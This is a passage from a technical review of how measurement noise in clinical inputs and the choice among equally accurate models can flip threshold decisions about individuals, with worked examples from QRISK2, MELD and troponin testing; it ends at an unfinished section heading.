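# Individual arbitrariness in high-stakes model decisions under realistic input noise

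## When a decision about one person is arbitrary

A decision about one person that is based on a model or scoring rule is individually arbitrary if an equally defensible measurement of that person, or an equally accurate model, would have changed it. Hospitals, lenders and parole boards use models and scoring rules to help decide who gets an organ, a drug, a loan or release. People close to the decision threshold are usually the most exposed to this arbitrariness.

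A hypothetical 58-year-old woman in England has never had heart trouble. Her doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status and ten other facts into QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Her score, the number the model computes from these facts, is 10.3%. As Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) explain in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, English guidelines at the time made a patient eligible for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10% or more, so she qualifies. That 10% is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. Her margin is the distance between her score and the threshold, here 0.3 percentage points.

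Suppose she comes back a month later with her health and habits unchanged, and a nurse repeats the measurements. Her cholesterol and blood pressure both come out a little lower. The calculator, still using the same model, returns 9.8%, so she no longer qualifies.

A patient's estimated risk can also change when the measurements stay the same but the model changes. Pate and colleagues built a series of risk models from the records of about 3.8 million patients. The simplest used the same facts as QRISK2. The fullest added other medical conditions, the region and the calendar year, and used better estimates of missing values. Among patients whose risk was between 9 and 10% under the simplest model, the fullest gave women risks from 4.4 to 16.3% and men from 4.6 to 15.8%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% of cases. Yet a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a model correctly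 picks which of two patients will fall ill sooner, ranged only from 0.86 to 0.87. These patients started just below the threshold for a statin, so changing the model moves some of them above it. The same change could also mean that a woman just above the threshold is no longer offered one.

Most of the spread came from whether a model accounted for calendar year. Heart disease had been getting rarer by about 4% a year, so a model that allows for the decline is arguably just a better model, and this part of the spread seems not to be arbitrary. But the usual accuracy figures would have given someone almost no basis for choosing between the models.

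Both changes to the woman's treatment are flips, which are changes in the decision about a person when only the measurement or the model changes. A change of threshold is different. In 1997 the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting glucose level that defines diabetes from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L (Gounden and Moodley, 2025, *What's in a number*), so a person at 7.4 acquired a diagnosis without any change in their blood. An expert panel made that decision openly and for everybody at once, whereas a flip happens to one person and usually goes unnoticed. The woman's example assumes that the doctor follows the score. When a person makes the final decision, a changed score may not change the outcome, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes evidence on this as largely absent from the research on competing models.

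### Noise in the inputs

Input noise is the difference between the value a model receives and the true value. Its two basic forms are random error and systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. For example, someone who steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute may see 70.1, 70.4 and 69.9 kg. If a worn spring adds two kilos to every reading, the scale also has a systematic error, which laboratories call bias. Averaging repeated readings does not remove this error.

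The distinction between bias and random error is less firm than it looks. Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues (2018), in *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*, consider a patient whose samples go more or less at random to different laboratories within one organisation. Each laboratory has its own constant bias, but because the laboratory changes, the result may look just like random error to the patient.

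A second distinction is between analytical error and biological variation. If the same machine tests one tube of blood twice, the two results will differ slightly because of analytical error. If a healthy person gives blood on Monday and again on Thursday, the results will differ more, because the person's body has also changed. This natural fluctuation around a person's usual level is biological variation, and meals, stress, illness and the weather all contribute to it.

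*Your results may vary* (McCormack and Holmes, 2020) gives figures for analytical error and biological variation in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. A result of 44 mmol/mol is in the middle of the "prediabetic" range of 42 to 47. With analytical error alone, the laboratory could have reported anything from 41, which is just inside the normal range, to 47. When day-to-day biological variation is included as well, the patient's long-term level could be anywhere from 39 to 49, a range that covers normal, prediabetic and diabetic.

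Biological variation is generally larger than variation from the machine, though not for every test. Laboratories compare them using the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their mean. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* gives total bilirubin, a liver test, a CV of 21.8% within one person and 2.2% from the machine. For sodium, which the body regulates tightly, the machine's CV is larger, at 1.05% compared with 0.6% within one person. A more precise analyser would therefore do very little to make decisions based on bilirubin more consistent.

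Whether biological variation counts as error depends on the decision. If a patient's potassium is dangerously high this afternoon, the doctor needs this afternoon's value, not the patient's usual level. Prescribing a statin or diagnosing diabetes is a decision about the patient's health over years, so the "true value" is the usual level and day-to-day fluctuation is noise.

The times and events that models use as inputs can also be wrong. If a nurse draws blood at 13:20 but writes down 14:00, any model that uses the time since the last dose of a drug, or how fast a value is rising, has a wrong input even if the laboratory measured the sample correctly. Events can also be recorded late. If a court dismisses a charge on the 3rd but the dismissal reaches the parole board's database on the 24th, a score computed on the 10th still counts the charge. The delay between an event and its appearance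 in the data a model uses is called a reporting lag, and here it is three weeks. Repeating the calculation on the 11th would not reveal the error, because the dismissal would still be missing from the database.

### Equally accurate models

The other source of flips is the choice of model. Suppose a lender has a model that errs on 20% of test cases and considers any model whose error is within one percentage point of that just as good. Every model of the same kind that errs on at most 21% then belongs to the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines this set as all the models in a given class whose error exceeds that of a satisfactory reference model by no more than a stated tolerance. When models in the set give the same person conflicting predictions, this is called predictive multiplicity.

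The tolerance allows models that do slightly worse than the best one on the available data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) argues that the model with the lowest error on that data may not have the lowest error in use, so a small difference in error is a poor reason to exclude a competing model.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a statistical test and counted models as equal when the test found no difference between them. For one type of network on breast ultrasound images, accuracy varied by up to 16% between copies that still counted as equal. This standard is very generous, because failing to prove a difference between two models does not show that they are equally good, and more models will pass when there are fewer test cases. Any figure for predictive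 multiplicity depends on the standard used to count models as equal.

Competing models can arise from developers' choices, such as which facts about a person to include. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that they arise even when all those choices are fixed, from noise in the data and from randomness in training, such as in a neural network's starting values. A large Rashomon set does not necessarily mean that many people are affected, because thousands of models may agree on nearly everybody. The number affected depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the conflict may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests.

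### Unstable and wrong

A decision's stability does not determine whether it is correct. For example, if an analyser reads HbA1c three units too high, a patient whose true level is 46 gets a result of about 49 and is wrongly diagnosed with diabetes. Repeat tests on the same analyser will very probably lead to the same wrong diagnosis.

Models can share a mistake in the same way. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of several networks to diagnose medical images, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. Some images received the wrong diagnosis from every copy, so a second opinion from another copy would not have caught these errors.

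Suppose a loan applicant would repay, and half of the equally accurate models would approve them. If the bank happens to use one of those models, its decision is correct, but also lucky. Instability still implies some error, because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, one of them must be wrong. Often nobody can find out which one, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. With the statin, it is hard even to say what the right answer for one patient would be. A risk of 10% means that about one in ten such patients will fall ill, and the doctor cannot know which ones.

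Overall accuracy does not help find these cases, as Marx and colleagues show with a small example. There are 100 people and two yes-or-no characteristics, with 25 people in each of the four possible combinations. The true answer is "yes" for people who have exactly one of the characteristics and "no" for the rest. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted characteristics and compares the sum with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. There are four ways to do that, each 75% accurate and each wrong about a different group. Switching from one of these classifiers to another changes the decisions for 50 people, 25 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 75%.

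The example also shows why a flip rate, the share of people whose decision flips, means little until one knows what was compared. The flip rate is 50% between any two of the four classifiers but 100% across all four, because no one in the example gets the same decision from all of them.

Marx and colleagues built that case to be extreme, but a milder version occurs in real data. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved from a smaller network to one with almost four times as many parameters, average accuracy on X-rays barely changed, falling from 83.0% to 82.8%. Yet 5.2% of the images switched from unanimous agreement among the 50 copies to some disagreement, or the reverse. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed this change. Checking for fairness between groups would not solve the problem either. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) reports that methods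 for correcting group disparities can increase arbitrariness for individuals even when the fairness and accuracy figures both look good.

### Where the two lines of work came from

In the 1950s, medical laboratories began to monitor noise in their measurements by testing the same control sample repeatedly, plotting the results, and treating anything more than two standard deviations from the mean as a sign of trouble. Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *Internal quality control*, identify the weakness of this approach. The limits were based on the method's own scatter, so an imprecise method had wide limits, and those limits had no connection to what a doctor would do with the result.

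Much of the later work tried to make that connection. In 1974 James Westgard and colleagues introduced total error, which combines random and systematic error into the largest error a single result is likely to contain. In the 1990s experts began to derive quality limits from biological variation, and a 1999 conference in Stockholm agreed on a hierarchy of ways to set such limits. A later conference in Milan put the effect of errors on patients' outcomes at the top. This criterion comes closest to measuring how many decisions errors would flip, but Oosterhuis and colleagues report that it is workable for only a few tests, including HbA1c and cholesterol.

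The international guide for metrology, the general science of measurement, drops the idea of a "true value" and instead attaches to each result a measurement uncertainty, a range of values that one could reasonably believe. *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty* (Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an HbA1c of 48 with an uncertainty of 1, which puts the likely value between 47 and 49, on both sides of the threshold for diabetes. The paper adds that medical laboratories do not usually print the uncertainty on the report, and that it covers only the analytical stage, because nobody can quantify what happens to a sample before and after. The figure, where a doctor can get it, is therefore a lower limit on the total uncertainty. According to *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, this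 also matters for transfusions, drug doses and driving licences, for which some authorities rely on a blood marker of heavy drinking.

The work on competing models goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who named the "Rashomon Effect" (Breiman, 2001) after the Japanese film in which four people give a court very different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of them are typically within 1% of the best. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error.

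Breiman was concerned with explanation. If equally good models disagree about which variables matter, a scientist should not believe the explanation that any one of them suggests. He did not consider decisions about individual people, such as loans or parole. In 2020, Marx and colleagues extended this concern to individuals when they defined predictive multiplicity and argued that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) updated Breiman's experiment with several modern networks and described an arbitrary choice among them as a potential harm to individuals.

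Research on measurement uncertainty and research on model multiplicity have mostly developed separately. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on competing models and sorted them into ten categories, none of which is measurement error in the inputs. This is indirect evidence, and the separation is not total, since Breiman had already tied the Rashomon effect to small changes in the data. But Breiman meant the data used to train a model, whereas the problem for the woman with the 10.3% risk is noise in her own blood test on the day of the decision. A laboratory's uncertainty figure is calculated without considering changes in the rule for using the result, and a typical study of multiplicity treats the blood test result as fixed, so neither shows how likely she was to get the other answer when both could have been different.

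## How a small input error becomes a changed decision

An error in a blood test affects a decision in two steps. The error moves the score, by an amount that depends on how strongly the score responds to that test, and the new score may then fall on the other side of the threshold. QRISK2 has too many inputs to follow this by hand, but a liver score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) has only three. Transplant programmes use MELD to rank patients waiting for a liver, with the highest scores first. Emenena, Emenena and colleagues (2023), in *Model for End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) Score*, give the original formula:

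MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Here, ln is the natural logarithm. A hypothetical patient has true values of 4.0 mg/dL for bilirubin, 1.8 for INR and 1.6 mg/dL for creatinine. The patient's score is 5.24 + 6.58 + 4.50 + 6.43 = 22.75, which the hospital rounds to 23.

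### From the inputs to the score

Suppose the laboratory reads this patient's creatinine as 1.68 mg/dL instead of 1.60. At 1.6, the slope of the score in creatinine is 9.57/1.6, or about 6 points per mg/dL, so an error of 0.08 raises the score by about 0.48 points. The exact formula gives 0.47.

When all three tests have errors, the error in the score is roughly the sum of each slope times its own error. Squaring that sum and averaging over many repeated measurements gives the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard deviation:

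variance of score ≈ sum over inputs of (slope² × variance of input) + 2 × sum over pairs of inputs of (slope × slope × covariance)

NIST, the US standards agency, calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty. It approximates the score as a straight line over the range of the errors. The covariance terms measure whether two inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, and are zero if the errors are unrelated.

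Because the score uses the logarithm of each input, the slope is the coefficient divided by the value. The standard deviation of the input is its CV times the value, so the value cancels out and each input contributes its coefficient times its CV. With an illustrative CV of 5% for every test, the contributions are 0.19 points from bilirubin, 0.56 from INR and 0.48 from creatinine. Their squares add up to 0.578, and the square root of that is σ, the standard deviation of the score, which is 0.76 points. Adding the three contributions directly would give 1.23, which is too large because unrelated errors partly cancel.

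Errors in different inputs can be related. If a patient drinks a lot of water before the test, it dilutes several substances in the blood at once. If every pair of errors in the MELD example had a correlation of 0.5, σ would rise from 0.76 to 1.02. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the international reference on the subject, says that leaving out such dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions when someone compares a result with a limit.

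### From the score to the decision

Suppose the next liver will go to someone with a reported score of 23 or more. Because the hospital rounds, the real threshold is 22.5, and the patient's margin is 0.25 points. The decision flips if the error is more than 0.25 points downward. For normally distributed error with standard deviation σ and a margin m, the probability of this is

flip probability = Φ(−m/σ)

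where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here m/σ is 0.33, and the probability is 37%. There is also a 16% chance that the hospital reports 24 or more, so the patient gets the correct score of 23 less than half the time.

The chance that noise flips a decision depends only on the ratio of margin to noise. It is 16% for a person one σ from the threshold, 2.3% at two σ, and about 0.1% at three. Large coefficients alone do not make a score fragile, because doubling every coefficient doubles both the margins and the noise.

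The doctor sees only a measured score. Suppose the doctor knows only that one measurement gave 22.75. A second measurement will differ from it because both contain errors, and the standard deviation of that difference is √2 × 0.76, or 1.08 points. If true scores just above and just below 22.75 are about equally common, the chance that the second score falls below 22.5 is about 41%.

Laboratories use the same √2 to calculate the reference change value, the smallest difference between two of a person's results that they would not attribute to noise. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* gives this value as 19% for creatinine in one laboratory, at 99% confidence. A 19% rise in creatinine adds 1.7 points to MELD, so a change that this laboratory would treat as possible noise can move a patient past everyone whose score is one point higher.

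### The same patient with published figures

The 5% was a round number. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* provides analytical and biological CVs for bilirubin and creatinine. For INR, Munir, Schapkaitz and colleagues (2024) tested a portable device in *A Comprehensive Clinical Assessment of the LumiraDx International Normalized Ratio (INR) Assay*. They found an analytical CV of 3.63% on a control sample with a low INR, which is closer to this patient's 1.8, and 2.24% on one with a high INR. Because the CV can differ between low and high values, Ćelap and colleagues recommend that laboratories estimate uncertainty from long-run quality control at concentrations near the decision limits.

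| Input | Analytical CV | Effect on MELD, analytical only | Biological CV | Effect on MELD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 2.24% | 0.08 points | 21.8% | 0.83 points |
| INR | 3.63% | 0.41 points | left out | 0.41 points |
| Creatinine | 4.59% | 0.44 points | 5.95% | 0.72 points |
| Whole score (σ) | | 0.60 points | | 1.17 points |

The chance of a reported score of 22 or less is 34% with analytical error alone and 41% with biological variation as well. Bilirubin has the smallest coefficient and accounts for only 2% of the variance from analytical error, but for half of the total variance once biological variation is included.

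Almost doubling σ made little difference to this patient, whose chance of a flip was already close to 50%. It matters much more to someone further from the threshold. For a patient two points above it, the chance of a flip rises from 0.05% to 4.4%.

These figures leave out the biological variation of INR. They also leave out errors in taking and handling the sample, which *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* counts as a third part of total variation. Both omissions make σ too small. But σ falls from 1.17 to 1.03 with the creatinine values in *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults*, where Zhai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured an analytical CV of 1.7% and quote a biological CV of 4.4% from the European database. Their volunteers, who gave blood every half hour for two hours, had a biological CV of only 2.9%, so the size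 of the noise also depends on the time between tests.

Those volunteers were healthy students, and a failing liver may fluctuate differently. *Variability of noninvasive MRI and biological markers in compensated cirrhosis* (Bradley, Cox and colleagues, 2022) followed 28 patients with stable cirrhosis and found a typical year-to-year CV of 8.6% in the MELD score itself, or about 0.65 points at the group's average score of 7.5. This is well below 1.17, but scores that low are close to the bottom of the scale, where much of the variation in the inputs does not affect the score. The study shows that variation of this general size occurs in real patients, but not how large it is at a score of 23.

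### Three ways to count flips

Published flip rates often differ because their authors counted different things. A study may count:

- **Flips against the true value:** the measured score and the true score are on opposite sides of the threshold.
- **Repeat disagreement:** two measurements of the same person are on opposite sides.
- **Possible flips:** some error within a stated range would change the decision, however unlikely that error is.

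For the patient at 22.75, with σ at 0.76, a measurement has a 37% chance of flipping the decision that the true value would give. Two repeat measurements lead to different decisions if exactly one is on the wrong side of the threshold, which has a probability of 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or 47%. A study that counts every patient whose decision could flip would count this patient as one whole case.

A patient's decision flips exactly when the threshold lies between the two scores being compared. Let g be the density of scores at the threshold, meaning the share of all patients per point of score. If scores are spread evenly near the threshold, the share of patients whose decisions flip is g times the average distance between the two scores.

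For flips against the true value, that distance is the average size of one error. If errors are normally distributed, this is √(2/π) × σ, so the flip rate is about 0.80 × g × σ. For repeat disagreement, the distance is the average size of the difference between two measurements. That difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so its average size is √2 times as large as that of one error, and the flip rate is about 1.13 × g × σ. Possible flips include everyone so close to the threshold that an error within the stated range could move them across it. With the usual 95% range of 1.96σ on either side, this share is 3.92 × g × σ.

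Suppose 4% of patients fall within each one-point band of MELD near the threshold, and σ is again 0.76:

| What the study counts | Formula | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flips against the true value | 0.80gσ | 2.4% |
| Repeat disagreement | 1.13gσ | 3.4% |
| Possible flips, 95% range of the score | 3.92gσ | 12% |
| Possible flips, all three inputs at the worst end of their own 95% ranges | 4.81g | 19% |

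Every row uses the same laboratory and the same patients. The last row assumes that all three tests are badly wrong in the same direction at once, which almost never happens if their errors are unrelated. Its 19% is therefore eight times too high as an estimate of how many decisions noise changes. It is still useful for finding people whose decisions are safe, because no decision outside the 19% would flip even with errors that large.

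### Rounding, limits and jumps

Rounding removes some errors and enlarges others. An error that takes MELD from 22.6 to 23.4 disappears, while one that takes it from 22.4 to 22.6 becomes a whole point. With σ at 0.76 and true scores spread evenly between whole numbers, about 54% of measurements round to a different whole number than the true score does. Most of these changes don't affect a decision that depends on a single threshold, but any of them may change who comes first in a ranking.

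Laboratories round the inputs too. If a laboratory reports creatinine to one decimal place, 1.6 mg/dL stands for anything from 1.55 to 1.65. NIST's rule for a value that could be anywhere in a range is to divide half the width of the range by √3 to get the standard deviation. Here that is 0.029 mg/dL, or 1.8% of this patient's value, slightly more than the 1.7% that Zhai and colleagues measured for their analyser. By the same rule, if a nurse's time entry could be wrong by up to 30 minutes in either direction, its standard deviation is about 17 minutes.

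MELD also has floors and caps. The formula treats any input below 1 as 1 and any creatinine above 4 as 4, and *Low sphingosine-1-phosphate plasma levels are predictive for increased mortality* gives limits of 6 and 40 for the total score. Beyond a limit the slope is zero, so small errors have no effect. This protects many people, since Kaya, Quast and colleagues (2026), in *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation*, found creatinine below 1.0 in 55% of samples from a German hospital and 41% of records from American transplant centres.

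For a patient exactly at the floor, errors can only raise the score. If true creatinine is 1.0, a reading of 0.95 changes nothing, but a reading of 1.05 raises the score. Random error with a CV of 5% then adds 0.19 points on average, even though the laboratory's errors are balanced. At the cap, errors can only lower the score. The limits depend partly on which version of the formula a country uses. A small error in measuring a creatinine of 3.5 changes the score under the original formula, but not under MELD 3.0, a newer version that caps creatinine at 3.0.

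Some rules make the score jump. A patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week gets a creatinine value of 4, whatever the laboratory measured. For the patient at 22.75, this rule would add 8.8 points and produce a reported score of 32. If a clerk misdates one dialysis session so that it falls on the wrong side of the seven-day limit, the error is more than ten times σ.

The version of MELD that adjusts for low sodium also has a jump, because the formula that Kaya and colleagues give applies the adjustment only if the original score is above 11. With a sodium level of 130, a patient at exactly 11 stays at 11, while a patient just above 11 goes to 18. A tiny error in any of the three original tests can cause that difference.

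Decision trees consist entirely of such jumps. Suppose a tree sends patients with creatinine above 1.65 to a high-risk group and the rest to a low-risk group. For a patient whose true creatinine is 1.6, the slope is zero, so the propagation formula gives a σ of zero and predicts no flips. But with a CV of 5%, the laboratory will report a value above 1.65 about 27% of the time. Averaging hundreds of trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the slope between them is still zero. The formula is also inaccurate, though less severely, when the score is curved and the errors are large. With a CV of 22%, a bilirubin reading one standard deviation too low reduces MELD by 0.93 points, while a reading one standard deviation too high increases it by only 0.75.

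The remedy in these cases is to replace slopes with JCGM's Monte Carlo method, which draws thousands of sets of plausible input values, runs the actual model on each set, and examines the distribution of results. It handles floors, caps and jumps without special treatment, but it still needs the right error distributions and dependencies between inputs.

### Errors in one direction

Random error moves some people up across the threshold and others down. If scores are spread evenly near the threshold, the two groups are the same size, and the number of people who qualify stays the same. If scores thin out above the threshold, as they usually do when few people qualify, more people cross upward than downward because more people are just below it than just above it.

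Systematic error shifts everyone's measurements in the same direction. The most common method of measuring creatinine, the Jaffé method, relies on a colour change, so bilirubin, which is coloured, can distort the reading. Kaya and colleagues prepared samples with known amounts of both substances and fitted a formula to correct the Jaffé reading. For a patient with a measured creatinine of 1.6 and bilirubin of 4.0, the formula gives a corrected creatinine of 1.55. This correction lowers the patient's MELD score by 0.28 points, which after rounding changes the reported score from 23 to 22.

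Suppose a laboratory's method makes every score 0.28 points too high, on top of random error with σ = 0.76, with the same 4% of patients per point. The share of flips against the true value rises only from 2.4% to 2.6%, but upward flips increase from 1.2% to 1.8% of patients, while downward flips fall from 1.2% to 0.7%. Repeat disagreement does not change, because both measurements contain the same 0.28-point error.

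Real comparisons show the same lopsided pattern. *Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation* (Kaya and colleagues) reports that, across 1,013 samples, the Jaffé method gave the higher MELD score in 16.1% of cases and the enzymatic method in only 1.5%. The effect may be larger for INR. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes differences of 15 to 20% between test chemicals in patients with advanced liver disease, despite equivalent calibration. These differences change the MELD score by 1.6 to 2.0 points, more than any of the estimates of σ above.

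A hospital's routine can also push every score the same way. Zhai and colleagues gave healthy volunteers half a litre of water, and the volunteers' creatinine fell by an average of 2.8% within an hour. The researchers judged this clinically insignificant because it was well within the reference change value. But if the other two tests in the MELD formula stayed the same, that fall would lower the score by 0.27 points, just enough to turn the example patient's 23 into a 22. A hospital that lets patients drink before the test would therefore report slightly lower scores than one that does not.

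### Noise in training and noise in use

So far we have treated the model as a fixed formula with noise added to its inputs. Developers also fit models to noisy measurements, which changes what the predictions mean.

Some people with very high blood pressure readings really have pressure that high, while others were measured on a bad day, so the group has fewer strokes than it would if every reading were exact. In a model fitted to such readings, the predicted risk of stroke therefore rises less steeply with blood pressure. If the noise is the same when the model is used, its predictions are right on average: among people given a 10% risk, about 10% will have a stroke. Correcting further for noise is unnecessary and would make the predictions less accurate.

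This does not prevent individual flips. A woman whose predicted risk is 10.3% may still get 9.8% next month, and both predictions can be correct on average for people with those readings. Showing that a model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match observed frequencies, therefore does not show that its decisions are stable.

Input errors do more harm when the noise differs between training and use. Suppose true blood pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and a single reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Researchers train a model on the average of three readings, which cuts the error variance to a third. The best estimate of a person's true distance from the population mean is then 87% of the measured distance, since 15² / (15² + 10²/3) = 0.87. But the clinic using the model takes only one reading, so the correct figure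 there is 69%. A patient who reads 30 mmHg above the mean is probably about 21 above, but the model's prediction is based on an estimate of 26.

If the rule is to treat anyone the model puts at least 20 above average, it selects 7.7% of people when each has three readings and 10.1% when each has one, even though their health is the same in both cases. Measurements that are better in use than in training also cause a mismatch, because the model then shrinks real differences.

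For MELD, nobody can check how well the two match because, as Kaya and colleagues point out, the original publications do not specify how the laboratories measured creatinine. The first studies also lacked patients with high bilirubin, whose creatinine measurements are least reliable.

### Adding the choice of model

If input noise and the choice of model are independent sources of variation, their variances add:

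total variance = input variance + model variance

Model variance here means how much one person's score varies between equally accurate models given the same inputs. The total standard deviation then replaces σ in all the formulas above.

The woman in the earlier example had a heart risk of 10.3%, and the threshold was 10%. If input noise gives her score a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, she has a 38% chance of falling below the threshold. The range that Pate and colleagues found for women near the threshold would correspond to a standard deviation of about 3 points across models if it were normal. If 1 point remains after setting aside the effect of calendar year, the total standard deviation, including input noise, is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points, and her chance of a flip rises only to 42%. For a woman at 12%, it rises from 2.3% to 7.9%, so measuring input noise alone would miss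 most of her chance of a flip.

Because the variances add, the larger source accounts for most of the total variance. If input noise has a standard deviation of 1.17 points and the choice of model has one of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is 1.21, and making the model perfectly stable would reduce it only to 1.17.

Simple addition fails when competing models rely on the noisy input to different degrees. One model may give creatinine a large weight, while an equally accurate one relies on a steadier input. The noise then causes a different amount of score variance in each model, so there is no single input variance to put into the formula. If the measurement errors are independent of which model the hospital picks, the total variance is the average of the input variances under each model plus the variance between the models' average scores.

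The case is harder when the same error affects both the model and the measurement. Suppose a hospital fits a model to records from its own laboratory, which reads creatinine 7% too high. The fitted model compensates for the high readings, so the two errors cancel and patients get sensible scores. If the hospital then buys an accurate analyser and keeps the model, every patient's score will be too low. Treating the errors as independent overstates the total error before the purchase, and testing the new analyser on its own would not reveal the problem afterwards.

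## Simulations that vary test results, readings and recorded times

The formulas above give the chance of a flip for one patient whose margin and noise are known. To estimate how many people in a population would get a different decision, researchers run simulations. They keep the model fixed, change the test results, readings and recorded times in a set of patient records by plausible amounts of error, and count the decisions that change.

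### One blood test

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Some emergency departments send patients with chest pain home after a single test if their troponin is below 5 ng/L. In *Impact of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay imprecision*, Li, Tew and colleagues (2024) simulated analytical error in this test for 48,282 patients from a trial. They treated each recorded result as the true value, added a normally distributed error, and rounded to a whole number as hospitals do. They repeated this 100 times and counted flips relative to the assumed true value.

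With an error of σ = 0.5 ng/L (a CV of 10% at the threshold), 15.9% of patients with a recorded value of 5 moved into the low-risk group, as did 0.1% of those with a value of 6. The formula Φ(−m/σ), where m is the margin, predicts both figures. A value of 5 rounds to 4 only if it falls below 4.5, so its margin is 0.5, or one σ, and a value of 6 has a margin of three σ. With a CV of 20%, the shares rise to 31.1% and 6.7%.

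The patients' records, unlike a formula, make it possible to estimate the harm from flips. At a CV of 10%, the error would have put about one patient in 10,000 into the low-risk group during a heart attack. Even at a CV of 50%, when 42.1% of patients at 5 ng/L flip, the figure is only 8 in 10,000. Flips are common near this threshold but seldom dangerous, because heart attacks are rare on both sides of it. A flip in the other direction keeps a low-risk patient in hospital for more tests. This also matters, because an earlier trial found that the single-test rule shortened hospital stays by three hours.

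A CV of 10% is optimistic for many hospitals. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 35 Canadian hospital laboratories in which fewer than a third achieved a CV of 10% or less at such low thresholds. *Myocardial Infarction Can Be Safely Excluded by High‐sensitivity Troponin I Testing* explains that the US drug regulator allows a CV of up to 20% for reported results, and that a test's CV generally rises as the concentration falls. A low CV at a higher concentration therefore doesn't show that a test is as precise near these thresholds. For example, *Rapid risk stratification of acute coronary syndrome* gives a CV of 2.7% for a related troponin test at St Thomas' Hospital in London, but that was measured at 27.9 ng/L.

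Simulations that add random error also miss faults that affect only some patients. *Acute Phase Response and Non-Reproducible Elevated Concentrations* compared troponin tests from two manufacturers. One test misclassified heart injury, relative to the other, in about 10% of the people tested, and about half of those people had results that varied between runs. The problem arose in patients with infections or inflammation. A simulation that draws every patient's error from the same distribution would spread these errors across all patients.

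### Cholesterol, blood pressure and age

In *Impact of clinical input variable uncertainties on ten-year atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk*, Gupta, Schiros and colleagues (2016) studied the Pooled Cohort Equations, a heart-risk calculator with several noisy inputs. At the time, American guidelines used the equations to decide who should consider a statin, with thresholds at ten-year risks of 5% and 7.5%.

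The main analysis covered 1,805 white and African American participants in a national health survey who were aged 40 to 75 and had no history of heart disease or stroke. The researchers calculated each person's risk from the recorded values. They then calculated the highest and lowest risk the person could have if total cholesterol, HDL ("good") cholesterol and systolic blood pressure were each up to 10% off in either direction, and age up to one year off. They counted a person as able to cross the threshold if it lay between the recorded risk and one of those extremes. One man with a recorded risk of 5.8%, for example, could have had a risk anywhere from below 5% to above 7.5%.

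At the 7.5% threshold, 12.57% of participants were below it but could have been above, and 11.36% were above it but could have been below. The total is 23.93%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 24%. (The paper's text gives 12.36% for the second group, but only the table's 11.36% fits the total.) At the 5% threshold, which the researchers applied only to the 1,292 people without diabetes, the total was 24.15%.

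The same errors affected groups very differently. Among people without diabetes, they could move 38.3% of African American women across the 7.5% threshold, but only 14.8% of African American men. The women were split almost evenly around the threshold, while the equations put 86% of the men above it, many too far above for a 10% error to bring them below.

These figures count possible flips, so they are upper bounds, like the 19% in the MELD example. A person reaches the highest or lowest risk only if every input has the largest possible error and all the errors move the risk in the same direction.

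A rough calculation suggests that errors of up to 10% would change the decision for something like 3 to 6% of the participants, compared with the 24% counted as possible flips. The calculation ignores age and assumes that each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −10% and +10%, that the errors are unrelated, and that people are spread evenly across the band of risks where a flip is possible. The lower figure also assumes that the three measurements affect the risk equally. If a 10% error in one measurement shifts the risk by one unit, the worst case is three units in either direction, so the band is six units wide. The average size of the combined error is only 0.81 units, so about 0.81/6, or 14%, of the people in the band would flip, which is about 3% of all participants. If a single measurement accounted for the whole effect, the average error would be half a unit in a band two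 units wide, so a quarter of the people in the band would flip, or 6% of all participants.

### Whether 10% is realistic

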